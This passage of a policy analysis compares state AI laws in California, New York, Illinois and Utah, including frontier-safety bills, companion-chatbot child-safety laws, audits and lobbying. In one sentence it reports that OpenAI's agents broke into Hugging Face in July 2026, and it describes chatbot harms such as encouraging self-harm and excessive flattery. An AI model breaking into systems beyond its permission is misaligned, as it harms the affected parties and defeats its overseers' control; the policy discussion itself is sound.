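Common Sense Media and the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, initially backed SB 243 but withdrew their support just before it passed. Mothers Against Media Addiction did the same, according to *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025* (Mithani, 2025). The advocates argued that negotiations had weakened the bill. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that one group criticized late exemptions for video games and smart speakers and a delay in some requirements. It also reports that two people briefed on the matter said the governor's office had consulted on the amendments.

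The record supports them on the exemptions. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly gives a definition that excluded only customer-service bots, and the final law exempts more. But the added exemptions are fairly narrow. For example, a game character loses its exemption if it can talk about mental health or self-harm. One duty arguably became stronger. The California Senate's *SB 243 (Padilla)*, an analysis of an earlier version, describes a protocol for responding to a user's suicidal thoughts. The final law also requires operators to prevent the chatbot from producing harmful content.

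The advocates' tactical position probably mattered more. They had a stronger bill, AB 1064, also headed to the governor, and two trade associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress, had come to support SB 243 as the milder alternative. SB 243 could give the governor a reason to reject AB 1064.

### The veto of AB 1064

The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have prohibited offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use, disordered eating or illegal acts; offering unsupervised therapy; having sexual conversations; putting flattery before facts or safety; or pursuing engagement at the expense of these safeguards. Its definition of a companion chatbot would have included general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

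Newsom wrote that restrictions this broad "may unintentionally lead to a total ban on the use of these products" by minors. He argued that teenagers need to learn how to use AI safely, and promised to work with legislators on another bill in 2026.

His reason has some force, because no developer can test every reply a language model might produce. CCIA's coalition pointed out that a chatbot giving ordinary advice on weight loss could encourage an eating disorder the user had not mentioned. The rule on flattery would have been even harder to apply, because it required someone to decide when a reply put a child's beliefs ahead of the facts. A cautious company facing private lawsuits over such judgments might well have excluded minors.

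The bill's defenders could answer that "foreseeably" limited the duty to failures a company should have expected, and that the Senate had already narrowed the list to the worst behavior. That is a good answer for sexual conversations and encouragement of self-harm, because a company that can't prevent those failures arguably shouldn't offer the product to children. But the governor had to sign or veto the whole bill, and the vaguer items on the list justified at least part of his concern.

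In Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the bill's sponsor blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar pressure campaign. Industry groups did run one, and CCIA (2025) led a coalition that formally asked for the veto on 19 September. Newsom's reason closely matched theirs. They may have persuaded him, or the objection may just have been obvious.

Newsom's veto message also includes a paragraph explaining what SB 243 already required. The displacement account predicts that a governor would cite one law when rejecting another, but here both the law he cited and the bill he vetoed concerned children and chatbots, and he did not mention SB 53.

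### Whether the two laws helped each other

The three bills had different authors and different organizations behind them.

| | SB 53 | SB 243 | AB 1064 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead author | Sen. Scott Wiener | Sen. Steve Padilla | Asm. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan |
| Outside sponsors | Economic Security California Action, Encode, Secure AI Project | None | Common Sense Media |
| Trade associations | Chamber of Progress opposed | CCIA and Chamber of Progress came to accept it; TechNet opposed | CCIA, Chamber of Progress and TechNet opposed |
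| Final Senate vote | 29–8 | 33–3 | 31–6 |
| Governor | Signed | Signed | Vetoed |

All the formal sponsors of SB 53 and SB 243 were Democrats, and Wiener was not among the seven on SB 243. The AI company Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists that bill's sponsors, and the votes on the two bills are from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) and *CA SB243* (2025).

The chatbot bills were a little more popular. In the Assembly, only one member voted against SB 243 and eight voted against AB 1064. But SB 53 didn't need support for child safety to pass, since it got 29 votes in the 40-member Senate and needed only 21. Vote counts also had little to do with what Newsom signed. He vetoed AB 1064, which did better in the Senate than SB 53.

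Legislators introduced SB 53 and SB 243 in January 2025, months before Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. SB 53 grew out of the 2024 veto and the governor's panel. SiliconANGLE credits the Raine case and Meta's leaked chatbot policy with building support for SB 243. This history best fits the addition account, because the two bills responded to different events and passed separately.

The governor's office grouped the two kinds of law together afterwards. *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (California Governor's Office, 2025) lists SB 53 among bills to protect children and make technology safer. Newsom had signed SB 53 two weeks earlier, so the grouping affected how the law was presented but played no part in passing it. It suggests that he saw no political harm in linking catastrophic risk with child safety.

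### Adam's Law

Newsom kept his promise of another bill on 10 September 2026, when he signed SB 1119, which lawmakers named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan, whose bills had competed for the governor's signature a year earlier, wrote it with Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Sen. Steve Padilla's office. An earlier version had passed the Senate 39–0, according to the California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists eight Democratic sponsors and one Republican. The Republican, Kate Sanchez, had voted against AB 1064 when it first reached the Assembly floor but later voted for its narrower final version.

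SB 1119 covers much of the same behavior as AB 1064 but replaces the near-ban with a duty to take reasonable precautions. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets out the main steps, most of which apply from July 2027:

1. The operator determines each user's age, using signals from app stores or operating systems where it can, or else gives every user the protections meant for children.
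2. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, it assesses the risk of physical, financial and severe emotional harm to children, along with privacy violations and illegal discrimination. It must document how it tested for these harms, then take reasonable measures to reduce the risks it finds.
3. For children, it turns off notifications and most memory of past conversations, and limits use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.
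4. It takes reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from doing any of 14 things, including encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious and using excessive flattery.
5. If a child seems in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it notifies a linked parent, provided this would not endanger the child, or offers a direct connection to a crisis line.

The first step closes the gap in SB 243 for companies that avoid learning their users' ages. Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's special duties towards users a company knows are minors, such as the three-hour reminder. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026), the new law takes effect in January 2027, but most of its requirements don't start until July. Unless a transitional provision covers those six months, minors could lose some protection during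 them.

An independent auditor must check each operator's compliance by January 2029, or before its first public release if that is later, and every two years afterwards. A modification that increases the risk to children also requires an audit. The lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury. The operator sends a summary to the attorney general and publishes a shorter one, although companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt until 2032. Character Technologies, the subject of the first lawsuits, would probably have qualified for the exemption.

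Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. An intentional violation affecting 100 children could cost $1.5 million, more than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Families can also sue over some of the duties, but only for actual harm, whereas SB 243 had allowed $1,000 per violation without proof of the amount lost.

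A broad coalition of trade associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended it, and the American Innovators Network objected to its costs for startups, according to the California Assembly's *SB 1119*. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Pinterest had publicly endorsed the bill by the time Newsom signed it. OpenAI had already accepted the principle of outside audits in January 2026, when it and Common Sense Media proposed the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) as a ballot measure.

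### The auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405

Newsom also signed two bills in 2026 on auditing AI in general. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems and models. Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. A July 2025 analysis, California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025), describes the bill's minimum standards as applying to audits under any state statute, so another law has to require the audit first. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* could therefore give the mistaken impression that developers must now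 submit to audits.

Adam's Law requires an independent audit of whether chatbot operators protect children, while SB 53 lets frontier developers decide whether anyone checks their precautions against catastrophe. California probably did not trade frontier safety for child safety, because SB 53 lost its audit requirement in 2025, a year before Adam's Law made audits compulsory for chatbots. The main child-safety bill of 2025, AB 1064, relied on a ban instead of audits.

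The two auditing laws better support the persistence account. McNerney justified SB 813 by citing threats to humanity, and a range of AI safety groups backed it, according to the California Assembly's *SB 813*. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the vetoed child-safety bill, defended outside audits as a protection for critical infrastructure as well as communities. Wiener was a coauthor of the April 2025 version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1405* (2025), and the bill came before Padilla's committee that July. Lawmakers from both agendas were therefore working on outside audits before the Raine lawsuit. If California later requires frontier audits, it will already have a registry of auditors.

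### What one state with one governor can show

California's legislature passed both kinds of law within three days in 2025 and added to both agendas the following year, which shows that a legislature can handle the two together. The case doesn't rule out that attention to chatbots weakened frontier law. Nobody can observe the version of SB 53 that would have passed in a year without chatbot suicides, and the governor might have accepted audits if he had been weighing fewer other technology bills.

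Newsom's preferences also make the comparison harder. He vetoed the strict bill in each area and signed a more moderate one the next year. SB 53 and SB 243 both rely on published protocols and reports to a state office, but his staff or advisers influenced the content of both, so the similarity may reflect what he would sign more than any connection between the two agendas. The second chatbot law also had advantages that SB 53 lacked, including another year of lawsuits and OpenAI's public support, so its stronger duties don't prove that legislators would always do more to protect children than to prevent catastrophe.

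California is also an unusual place to test either kind of law. The governor's office says that 32 of the world's 50 top AI companies are based there. That gives the state more power over frontier developers than most others have, and it gives those developers more reason to lobby in Sacramento. Other states may be able to copy California's chatbot rules more easily than its frontier rules. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that other states could adopt California's approach or New York's when their legislatures return in 2027.

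## Why did New York's RAISE Act survive?

New York's frontier safety law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, survived mainly because Governor Kathy Hochul was able to replace its text with language close to California's SB 53. The sponsors kept a short deadline for reporting incidents and gained a dedicated state office, but lost a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Parents angry about chatbots and social media campaigned for the bill, but Hochul did not give them the version they asked for.

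### How the bill passed

Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former computer engineer, proposed the bill on 5 March 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a Senate version three weeks later.

The first draft of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) resembled SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. The draft required a yearly independent audit and protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For a first violation, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 5% of what a company had spent on computing to train its frontier models, and up to 15% for later violations.

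Both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025, after removing the audits and whistleblower rules and replacing percentage-based penalties with fixed maximums. Legislators dropped the audits two months before Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, so the chatbot lawsuits that followed can't explain that decision.

The Senate's vote was nearly unanimous, according to IAPP, and BillTrack50 lists a Republican, Tony Palumbo, among the co-sponsors. But MultiState considered the bill's fate uncertain because Hochul could veto it. NetChoice, a technology trade association, asked her to, arguing that the bill would compel speech and punish developers for other people's misuse of their tools.

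### What Hochul changed

New York governors often agree to sign a bill only if legislators promise to revise it afterwards with a "chapter amendment". Hochul signed the RAISE Act on those terms on 19 December 2025. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her objection that the bill would have imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Legislators passed the promised amendment, S8828, by 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

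S8828 repealed the whole article that legislators had passed in June 2025 and replaced it with a new one. The table compares the June Senate bill with the final Senate text.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 training operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some smaller models derived from these | Over 10^26 training operations, counting later fine-tuning |
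| Companies | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Main duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue; basic reports from other frontier developers |
| Harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
| Main duties | Adopt a safety protocol and safeguards; don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework; disclose risk assessments |
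| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Officials in charge | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

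The biggest loss was the ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the final text, a developer that finds a serious risk can still release the model if it follows its own framework and describes the risk honestly. The final text also dropped the requirement that developers record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The passed bill would have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, but the final text provides only for penalties.

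The definition of a reportable incident also became narrower. The bill the legislature passed would have covered theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of its controls, or behavior that no user had requested, if the incident gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final text adopts California's definition, which leaves out many incidents that hurt nobody. If the law had been in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in under the legislature's definition, but it could have disputed that duty much more easily under the final one.

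Some changes made the law broader. The casualty threshold fell by about half, and frontier developers with less revenue must now report incidents. Large developers must now also report on the risks of using their models internally, as they must in California.

The final law closely resembles California's, and Berman and Oberfield conclude that it doesn't go much further in substance. In the governor's announcement, carried by EIN Presswire as *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Bores called it the strongest AI transparency law in the country. Several differences partly support his claim. California gives developers longer to report most incidents, at 15 days, and doesn't raise its $1 million maximum penalty for repeat violations, as New York does. New York also requires large developers to register, name their main owners and pay for the office that oversees them. But California's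 law protects some whistleblowers and took effect a year earlier.

The new office may turn out to be the most important difference, because it can write rules. It could require developers to provide more information after an incident. It probably couldn't restore the ban on risky releases, since the law authorizes rules that carry out its existing provisions and add reporting and publication requirements. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day, which is small for companies of this size. A company that ignored the requirement for a year would owe $365,000 plus its unpaid share of the office's costs.

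The state had begun to build this system by late 2026. The office, DIGIT, opened a registration portal, and the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A new center at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The center's work could partly make up for the missing audits, although the RAISE Act doesn't require developers to give it access to their models. In September, Hochul was also considering a requirement for emergency shutdown mechanisms, similar to the one in SB 1047, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

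### Which explanations hold up

California's law explains Hochul's signature better than it explains the legislature's vote. New York legislators passed the RAISE Act three months before Newsom signed SB 53, so they had no enacted law to copy, but by December Hochul had one. She said that New York's law "builds on California's recently adopted framework", and the amendment uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue and several of its definitions. Borrowing them answered her own complaint about vague duties. It also weakened the industry's argument about a patchwork of state laws, because the largest developers would soon have to meet similar requirements in California.

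This explanation is hard to separate from the one that the bill survived because Hochul weakened it, since she weakened it to match California's law. The evidence for weakening is strong. The maximum penalties fell by 90%, and Andrews, writing for IAPP, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. But the industry did not get everything it wanted, as Berman and Oberfield report that an effort to extend the deadline for reporting incidents to as many as 15 days failed.

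The short deadline is the best evidence that the sponsors' persistence mattered. Bores and Gounardes had to negotiate with Governor Hochul, and they still got a law that was stricter than California's in a few respects. Both men claimed a victory over powerful opponents, but their willingness to compromise probably mattered as much as their determination. If they had refused Hochul's terms, they could have ended up with a veto, as Wiener did in 2024.

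Public opinion is a weaker explanation. National polls show large majorities for AI safety rules, but a governor can't predict from answers to a general question how voters would react to a veto of this bill. The nearly unanimous Senate vote suggests that legislators saw little political danger in supporting the bill. That would help it pass, but it doesn't show that voters were demanding it.

More evidence suggests that child-safety cases helped the campaign. When the bill passed the Senate, Gounardes (2025) asked in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* whether parents would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags. Accountable Tech (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, backed the bill alongside youth activists. Gounardes also co-wrote a law requiring warning labels on addictive social media platforms, which Hochul signed at about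 the same time, according to Common Sense Media's *In Major Win for NY Kids and Families* (2025).

A week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, more than 150 New York parents urged her to do so. Some had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media. In a letter organized by The Tech Oversight Project (2025) and ParentsTogether, they wrote that the bill would stop a company from releasing a model that "encourages self-harm in minors". This greatly overstated the scope of the passed bill, which covered harm only if it killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage. The harm also had to come through a weapon of mass destruction or through conduct by the AI that would be a crime if a person did it.

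A lawyer could have argued that a chatbot used by millions of children might reach that number over time, because the passed bill did not require the harm to come from one incident. Hochul's amendment removed this possibility by adopting California's single-incident rule. The parents had asked her to sign the bill "as passed", but she insisted on replacing it. The Tech Oversight Project nevertheless credited parents with helping it become law. The parents may have made a veto more embarrassing, but they had little visible influence on the final text.

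In the same few weeks that she signed the RAISE Act, Hochul vetoed a health-data privacy bill that critics had called unworkable (Troutman Pepper Locke, *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*). A general mood against technology companies therefore did not decide every bill that reached her. National politics may have given her another reason to sign the RAISE Act. President Trump had issued an order against state AI laws a week earlier (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025), and a veto could have made a Democratic governor look obedient to him.

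### The campaign against Alex Bores

The weaker text did not satisfy all of the bill's opponents. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors light regulation of AI, had made Bores its first named target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the group spent roughly $8 million against Bores, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

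Bores also had wealthy support. Public First Action, a group with links to Anthropic, spent around $11 million to help him, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*. Fortune (2026) described the race as the only US contest until then in which the two sides of the AI industry had fought each other.

Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher led 39% to 35%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). The $8 million in attacks could have decided a race that close, but Lasher also had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and the crowded field included Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautioned against treating the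 result as a simple victory for super PAC money.

Bores said in his concession speech that powerful people had wanted to make him "an example". If the campaign against him was meant to discourage other politicians from regulating AI, there is little sign so far that it worked in New York. Hochul signed the RAISE Act after the campaign had begun, and legislators passed its final version during the primary race. Bores stayed in the Assembly, where he had also sponsored a bill on chatbots.

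### New York's two companion chatbot laws

New York's first companion chatbot law took effect in November 2025, before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship with a user of any age. Operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours during it. They must also have a protocol for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, according to The Indian Express (2026).

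The second law, which Bores sponsored with Senator Gonzalez, goes much further. Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, during her re-election campaign, citing "too many tragic incidents" (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*). Common Sense Media said it had worked on the bill all year with legislators, parents and the state's attorney general.

The law lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors. A chatbot may not claim to be human or to have emotions, claim a personal or professional relationship with the child, or express personal opinions. It may not flatter the child, ask unprompted emotional questions, or use what it learned about the child's health in an earlier session. The law also bans sexual content and encouraging self-harm, secrecy or isolation.

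These rules apply to general chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as companion apps. A company must apply them to every user until it has determined that the user is an adult, and it can't rely on the user's word for that. It must offer at least one way of checking age that doesn't require government identification.

Violations can cost up to $25,000 each. A court could also order a company to shut down the chatbot, according to the Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. It could also order the company to delete models trained on unlawfully collected data, according to Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law*. By contrast, the final RAISE Act gives the attorney general no power to make a company withdraw a dangerous frontier model.

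Reports conflict on when the chatbot law takes effect. The Associated Press and LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, give 1 January 2027, Engadget gives six months after signing, and The Paypers gives 1 June 2027. If the earliest date is right, companies had about two months to build the age checks.

The main objection is that the law is vague. Tech:NYC, a local industry group, criticized its wording and warned against cutting children off from tools that help them learn, according to The Straits Times' *New York passes law restricting children’s use of AI chatbots*. Atkins (2026) reported in *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* that other business groups called the law unconstitutionally vague and too broad. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, which is not a trade group, also questioned how to distinguish ordinary responsiveness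 from prohibited behavior.

Homework help shows why this is a reasonable worry. The law doesn't define flattery, so a company can't be sure whether its chatbot may call a mediocre essay excellent. A chatbot that tutors might count as claiming a professional relationship or the role of an authority figure. And if a student mentions having dyslexia, the restriction on health information could stop the chatbot from taking the dyslexia into account the next day.

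The law gives companies less room for error than California's duty to take reasonable measures, because it covers features that produce a prohibited output "at any point during" an interaction. That holds even if, as supporters can argue, the rules target design features and a stray compliment needn't be a violation. The provisions on sexual content and encouragement of self-harm are much easier to defend, because companies can test for these outputs and have little reason to allow them.

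Hochul objected that the RAISE Act lacked specificity, but ten months later she signed a chatbot law with several undefined terms. This suggests that a governor may accept vaguer and stricter duties when a bill protects children. The comparison is imperfect, though, because by then another year of lawsuits had passed and she was running for reelection.

### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois legislators also passed a frontier safety bill without attaching child-safety provisions, while Illinois bills that combined the two subjects failed. The bill, SB 315, passed in the first half of 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to those in California and New York, with the addition of independent audits, which begin in 2028.

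Illinois's SB 315 suggests that a frontier AI bill can pass with its strongest duties intact. New York's sponsors dropped the audit requirement before their bill reached a vote, but Illinois legislators passed one a year later. By then, two large states had already imposed most of SB 315's other duties, so opponents had a harder time portraying it as a radical experiment.

OpenAI's endorsement also made SB 315 easier to pass. The company had a practical reason to support the bill. It already had to publish a safety framework for California and would soon have to file reports in New York, so a third, similar law would add less work than a completely different one. OpenAI's support for an audit requirement is still notable because its co-founder helped pay for the campaign against Bores, whose own law no longer contained one. But SB 315 is less demanding than the bill New York legislators passed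 in June 2025. An audit checks whether a company meets its duties, while New York's original bill would have banned the release of a model that was too dangerous.

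## What happened to bills that joined catastrophic risk and child protection?

In early 2026, legislators in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah introduced bills that combined frontier safety duties with child protection. None appears to have become law. Connecticut enacted a law covering both subjects, but its frontier part does little more than protect whistleblowers. Combining the two subjects has therefore not yet led a legislature to pass strong frontier duties, though there are few cases, and the White House intervened in the best documented one.

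### The shared text and its likely authors

The combined bills were SB 3261 and HB 4705 in Illinois, LB 1083 in Nebraska, HB 1898 in Tennessee and HB 286 in Utah. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* says they build on the frontier AI laws of California and New York.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (SB 3261) shares much of its wording with the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (HB 286, 2026). Both take most of their definition of catastrophic risk from California's SB 53. They also share an unusual test for harm to children, which is whether a chatbot's behavior towards a minor would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress if a human had behaved that way. Both cover only chatbots with at least a million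 monthly users.

Bills name their sponsors but not the outsiders who helped write them, so who wrote the shared text can only be inferred. The most likely source is two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, which had also sponsored SB 53. Both praised the Utah bill in its launch announcement, Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, which credits AI experts and child safety groups with "extensive input". The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, an article hostile to the bills, reports that both groups registered to lobby on Nebraska's bill and calls that bill nearly identical to Utah's. This is good evidence of a shared campaign, but it doesn't prove who wrote the text.

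### What Utah's bill would have required

HB 286 applied to companies that had trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties applied only to those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers would have had to publish and follow a public safety plan with much the same contents as the framework SB 53 requires.

A large developer whose chatbot had a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors would also have needed a child protection plan. The plan would have had to describe how the company assessed and reduced risks to children, used outside evaluators and responded to incidents. The company would have had to publish a summary of its child-safety assessments before adding a new model to the chatbot, and a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model.

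Companies had 15 days to report either kind of incident to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The bill kept California's 24-hour deadline for catastrophic-risk incidents that posed an imminent danger. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, the same amounts as in New York's final law.

In some ways the bill was stricter than California's. It would have required reports of stolen model weights even if nobody was hurt, and of any loss of control that materially increased catastrophic risk. Its whistleblower protections would have covered anyone paid to work for a frontier developer, while California's cover only staff whose jobs involve safety incidents. Employees who suffered retaliation could have sued for reinstatement and double back pay, according to a summary by Better Utah, an advocacy group.

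The child-protection part was weaker than it looked. It applied only to frontier developers with $500 million in revenue, so it probably would not have covered Character Technologies, the company Megan Garcia sued over her son's death. It also did not prohibit any particular chatbot behavior, so a company could have complied easily with a modest plan, as under SB 53.

The Illinois bills went further on both subjects. SB 3261 extended the child-protection duties to any company with a large chatbot and $25 million in revenue, whether or not it trained frontier models. It also barred large developers from using or deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, a ban similar to the one Governor Hochul removed from New York's bill. The House version, HB 4705, provided for third-party audits of large frontier developers, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official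 summary, *Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026).

### How HB 286 died

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked in sales at Google, sponsored the Utah bill. A committee of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) approved it 8–0 on 27 January, with two members absent. On the House floor, Fiefia told the story of Adam Raine and accused the chatbot's maker of rushing its product out and ignoring its own safety protocols, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). The Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to "circle" the bill, or set it aside without a vote.

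On 12 February the White House sent the Utah Senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and calling it "unfixable". It gave no legal argument and proposed no amendments. The Utah House never voted on the bill, which died when the session ended on 6 March.

Fiefia blamed the memo for the lack of a vote, according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). UPR places the memo a few days before the House set the bill aside, but the list of actions in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the House circled it on 5 February, a week before the memo, which complicates Fiefia's account. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 15 February that White House officials had spent the previous two weeks privately urging Fiefia not to move the bill forward. Federal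 pressure may therefore have begun before the House acted, and the memo may then have ended any chance of a revival.

PBS Utah's *What's Next for Bills That Didn't Pass the Legislature* (2026) confirms that the bill never reached the Utah Senate, though some later accounts say it died there. This matters because a defeat in the Senate would suggest that the combination had enough support to pass at least one chamber.

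Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws had hinted at an exemption for child safety, but the administration still opposed HB 286, which included child-protection provisions, as the law firm Mintz (2026) noted. The White House never publicly explained its objection. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reports that the bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, told reporters the objection concerned national security but did not elaborate when asked.

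House Speaker Mike Schultz also cited national security, saying he could understand the administration's concern about states legislating on the subject. The bill's text gives this objection little support. The bill excluded the federal government's lawful activities from its definition of catastrophic risk, let companies redact their published plans to protect national security, and allowed the state office to create alternative procedures if the federal government adopted equivalent or stricter reporting rules. A stronger objection is that separate state rules for frontier developers make a single national policy harder to achieve. That objection applies to any state frontier law, which may be why the White House saw no way to fix the bill.

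Utah's leaders treated the two subjects differently. Schultz said the House would "for sure" proceed with HB 438, a separate bill on companion chatbots, but would only keep studying HB 286 (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). Governor Spencer Cox had distinguished developing a model to compete with China from selling sexualized chatbots to Utah's children. Schultz gave federal concerns as his reason for holding back HB 286, and those would have remained without HB 438. The child-safety bill therefore may not have displaced the one with frontier duties, although it looks that way because the House advanced the first and shelved the second.

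HB 438, a bill solely about chatbots that Fiefia also sponsored, failed too. It passed the House 68 to 1 on 20 February but lost in the Senate 12 to 15 on 5 March, according to Better Utah. By then it had apparently been softened, with reminders for minors every three hours instead of every hour. Child protection was therefore not popular enough in the Utah Senate to guarantee the passage of other measures attached to it.

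In April Axios reported that White House officials had asked lawmakers in Republican-led states besides Utah to change their AI bills. In Florida the House speaker refused to bring up an AI bill that the Senate had passed and Governor Ron DeSantis supported, and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Some Republicans objected publicly. Fifty of the party's state lawmakers signed a letter defending legislation on both the risks at leading AI labs and harm to young people, which suggests the combination had some appeal within the party.

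After defying the administration, Fiefia defeated a sitting Republican state senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5% in a primary on 23 June and went on to win the seat, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The result shows that a Utah Republican can sponsor a frontier bill and still win election, but not that the bill won him votes, because primaries also depend on local matters and the opponent's record.

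### The charge of smuggling

The Dossier accused left-wing activists of using children "to smuggle AI regulation into red states". It said their standard method was to find Republicans who are skeptical of AI, present the regulation as child protection, commission polls and hire people with local Republican credentials. It called HB 286 a compliance framework for a few large AI companies, copied almost word for word from SB 53, and called the child-safety language "mere window dressing".

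As evidence, The Dossier reported that Encode gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign five days before he introduced the bill, and that the Secure AI Project hired a former Republican speaker of the Utah House to lobby for it. The publication is openly partisan, and even if both reports are accurate, advocacy groups routinely donate to politicians who already agree with them. The more serious part of the charge concerns the bill itself, whose child-protection duties depended on how much computing power a company had used to train a model. That has little to do with whether the company's chatbot is safe for a 14-year-old, and someone whose only aim was to protect children would probably have drafted the bill differently.

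The sponsors were fairly open about what the bill contained, so "smuggling", which implies concealment, is a poor description. The launch announcement began with the most severe risks from advanced AI and named both children and public safety. In committee, Fiefia said he was asking companies to "just tell us how you're going to keep our kids safe", and he made the same request about the public. The bill's text puts the public safety plan before the child protection plan. Fiefia also sponsored HB 438, which contained restrictions on companion chatbots and no frontier duties. That is evidence of his sincerity, since he had no need for a second bill if he only wanted cover for frontier rules.

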